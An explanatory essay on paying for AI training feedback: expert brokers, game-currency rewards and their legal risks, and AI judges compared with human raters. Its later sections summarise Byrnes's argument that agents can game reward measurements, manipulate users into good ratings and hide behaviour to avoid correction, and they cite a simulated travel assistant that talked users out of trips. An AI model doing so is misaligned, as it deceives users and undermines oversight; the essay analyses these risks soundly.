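Brokers and their investors sometimes pay for feedback before there is a customer for it. Yupp's investors did this, and the company closed when too little demand followed. AfterQuery raised $30 million at a valuation of $300 million and says its annualised revenue has passed $100 million. It also argues that the supply of experts now limits AI progress more than computing does. That may be true in some fields, but AfterQuery sells experts' time and so benefits if people believe it.

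A game publisher might pay for feedback to improve its own product, since a companion that annoys players could drive them away. Many studios could afford the short job in the table. Otherwise, the money still comes from an AI developer, and the publisher is mostly selling its players' attention, as mobile games do when they replace an advertisement with a judging task. Similarly, Arena's visitors get their answers for free, so someone else has to pay for the computing.

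Public and charitable funders have supported several of these projects. The European Union helped fund Project Discovery, the French government runs compar:IA, and the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme helped pay for the Minecraft comparisons. The US National Science Foundation partly funded *Human or Synthetic?*. Such funders can pay for data that no company would buy, and they can let everyone use it. But a grant for one fixed dataset is better suited to testing agents than to training them, because judgements used for training go out of date.

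### What game currency costs

Paying players in coins for feedback has costs, which appear when players spend the coins. The feedback may look free because a studio can create a million coins at almost no expense.

Suppose players hold a trillion coins, and the game destroys as many through fees and repairs as it creates. A feedback scheme that adds 10 billion a month increases the total by 12% in a year. If there is nothing more to buy, the prices players charge each other will probably rise by about as much, so players who gave no feedback will help pay for the scheme. The studio can prevent this by raising fees or selling items itself, since both take coins out of circulation.

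The other cost is lost sales. *Banking in video games and virtual worlds*, a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives exchange rates for Robux, the currency of Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another. At the time, 100,000 Robux cost $1,000 to buy, but a user who had earned that many could exchange them for only $350. Only active creators who had earned at least 30,000 Robux could cash out.

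Roblox doesn't pay for AI feedback in the CFPB's account, but its rates show what such a payment might cost. If a studio pays a player 100 Robux, it loses up to $1 when the player would otherwise have bought them, 35 cents when the player cashes them out, and almost nothing when the player does neither. If 10% of players would have bought them and another 20% cash out, the average cost is

0.1 × $1 + 0.2 × $0.35 = $0.17

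Players may value the same payment at anything from nothing to $1, depending on what they want to buy. In EVE Online, Analysis Kredits lost most of their appeal once a player owned everything in the special shop. Handing out rare items also makes them less rare. Steam, a large online games store, gives this as a reason for not replacing stolen items.

The value can also differ between players without their knowing. According to the CFPB, some publishers adjust a player's odds of winning rare items based on their spending habits, giving better odds to people who are unlikely to spend money. If a studio paid raters with a chance at such items, two people could do the same work for very different pay.

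### Cashing out and fraud

A game studio can't fully control whether its currency is worth money. League of Legends doesn't let players cash out, but outside websites arrange sales. In Habbo Hotel, players used plastic chairs as money, although the designers had intended them as furniture.

If rewards can be exchanged for cash, people have more reason to steal accounts. The CFPB cites a survey of 10,000 players in which one in three said someone had hacked their account in the previous two years. Theft would be a particular problem for paid feedback, because someone who stole a trusted rater's account would also get its good record, and could answer carelessly until the record reflected it. Second Life charges 5% on withdrawals and typically takes about 30 days to process the first one. The delay gives it more time to notice fraud but makes the reward less attractive to honest players.

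High earnings can also turn play into a business. Axie Infinity, a game whose players earned a tradable token, had over 2.7 million daily users at its peak. Playing required digital pets that became very expensive, and a hierarchy of investors, managers and workers developed. The game's economy largely collapsed in 2022 after a state-sponsored group hacked it. If people could earn as much by judging AI agents, the opinions submitted from an account might no longer be its owner's.

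### Consumer, tax, labour and child-protection rules

The CFPB warned in a report that game accounts increasingly work like bank accounts but lack similar protection. Players who lost currency to thieves often got little help, and some who recovered money through their bank said Roblox then closed or locked their accounts. The report did not create any new rights for players.

The bureau tried to go further in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It proposed an interpretation of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a law that protects customers when money leaves their accounts without permission. The proposal would have covered game accounts used to buy virtual items from developers or other players, according to Perkins Coie's *CFPB Proposes Rule To Expand Regulation E to Crypto and Gaming Accounts*. The bureau withdrew it on 15 May 2025, saying it did not fit "current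 agency needs, priorities, or objectives", as Orrick's *CFPB withdraws EFT interpretive rule* (2025) reports. The bureau also said it would take further action if necessary, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The withdrawal left the Act unchanged, so it remained unclear whether a court would apply it to a game account. A player paid in game currency therefore has to rely mainly on the publisher's terms.

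Tax can apply even when nobody receives cash. Steam's terms state that players may owe tax on what they make from selling or trading items. This will hardly affect a player who earns a few coins, but someone who sells thousands of dollars' worth of rewards may need to keep records.

Labour law is harder to predict. A player who occasionally taps a picture to earn an extra life doesn't look much like an employee, but a studio that assigns long tasks, sets deadlines, checks the results and pays in money would look more like the brokers whose contractors are suing them. Paying in coins might not avoid the issue if players can sell them.

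Many of the raters would be children, since about 58% of Roblox's daily users were under 16 in the CFPB's figures. US law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service aimed at children collects personal information from anyone under 13, and a rater's record of answers could count as such information. Random payments like Yupp's scratch cards would also be a concern, because the US Federal Trade Commission has warned that loot boxes (purchases with random contents) may encourage compulsive spending in young players. A studio could limit paid judging to adults, but it would need a reliable way to check ages and would lose a large share of its raters.

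### AI judges

For many tasks, a developer may not need to pay people. Automatic checks already replace them where a program can test for success. For other tasks, the main alternative is another AI model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces the idea to a 2022 method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model chooses between answers according to written principles. A 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues found that using a model's choices worked about as well as using human labels.

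Human labels cost far more than labels from a model. The TikTok study paid 8.3 cents for each human label, while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) estimates that human labels for a large set of search results would cost $1.37 million, compared with $339 of computing for a model to do the same job.

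Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data bought with the same amount of money. They trained three small language models to be helpful and to summarise. For the synthetic data, one model wrote conversations ending in two possible answers, and another voted 32 times on which was better. Each synthetic example cost one to two cents, so for the helpfulness task $100 bought nearly 10,000 synthetic comparisons, compared with 76 human ones.

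Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. But most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, and adding more sometimes made a model worse. Human data continued to improve results on helpfulness, and at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. Mixing the two sources generally did worse than using the better one alone.

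This is good evidence for starting with synthetic data if money is tight, but an AI judge also decided which finished models were best, and it may have favoured those that had learned from another AI judge's preferences. The researchers compared the judge's choices with those of two team members on 50 pairs per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one person 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the two people agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge slightly more often. These samples are small, and agreeing with people on average doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

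A laboratory that spends billions can easily afford $13,000, so price alone is no reason to replace people with AI judges on short comparisons. AI judges would save much more on long tasks that cost $300 each to grade, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't test any tasks of that kind.

### Feedback from ordinary use

People also leave opinions online without being paid. One of the human datasets in the experiment, SHP, came from votes on Reddit. SHP treats one comment as better than another on the same post if the first was written later but still got a higher score. Training on SHP made all three models worse than they had been with no training.

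Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Reddit votes reflect humour, visibility and a community's norms as well as helpfulness. The comments were also written for a forum rather than as an assistant's answers, so their style may have caused some of the damage. Filtering the data by topic and score did not solve the problem. Comparisons by paid raters with clear guidelines did much better, which suggests that buyers are paying partly for the instructions.

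### Measured outcomes

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) think agents should learn mostly from the consequences of their actions. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which expert raters judge an action before anyone has seen its effects. If the raters underestimate an unfamiliar strategy, the agent will not learn it, even if it works better than any they know. A language tutor could instead learn from exam results, and a health assistant from heart rate and sleep.

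People would still give some of the feedback. Silver and Sutton count a person's report of whether a cake tasted good as a measured outcome, but they see an expert who marks the recipe as prejudging it. In their design, a neural network combines many measurements into one reward, and users' satisfaction adjusts how it combines them. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of training. They point to AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. But AlphaProof could check every proof within its software, while it may take months to find out whether a health assistant's advice worked.

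In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that an agent can cheat on measurements too. A fitness assistant rewarded for recorded steps can attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and a tutor rewarded for Spanish exam results can bribe the examiner. Asking users how they feel doesn't solve this, because a sufficiently capable agent could pressure or manipulate them into giving good ratings.

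Byrnes argues that if every available combination of measurements rewards dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing between them cannot help. He is anticipating the reply, which Silver and Sutton might make, that users' feedback would change the reward when something went wrong. Developers can currently switch off a misbehaving agent and correct its reward. He expects this to work for some time, but to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing.

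Byrnes's argument that measurements can be gamed is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the agent being very powerful. The simulated travel assistant that talked users out of their trips had found a similar trick. The argument applies equally to paid raters, since an agent could manipulate them too. His more alarming conclusion, that such agents would be indifferent to whether people live or die, depends on how the agents acquire their motives. Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly kind because they learned from human text, and he expects agents trained mainly on rewards to lack that influence. We don't yet know how much of it would survive in an agent that started as a language model and then learned from experience for years.

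### Where people still add something

Recent evidence that people notice things AI judges miss is fairly limited. The helpfulness results suggest that human comparisons contain information that a small AI judge's comparisons lack, but the synthetic answers also came from a weak model, and that may explain the ceiling. In the search study, human labels gave the best results on the collection they came from, and the model's labels came second. But Gunjal and colleagues found that human-written rubrics had no advantage over those a model wrote from a good reference answer.

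People are also needed to check whether an AI judge has gone wrong, which takes far fewer judgements than training does. Two AI judges in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment disagreed on 16% of helpfulness comparisons. If they disagreed as often on the 5,000 long tasks, experts could grade the 800 tasks in dispute and a random 200 of the rest. At $300 a task, this would cost $300,000 in wages, compared with $1.5 million for grading all 5,000. The random sample can reveal mistakes that both judges make. If both were wrong on 5% of the tasks where they agreed, the experts should find about ten of these mistakes in the sample.
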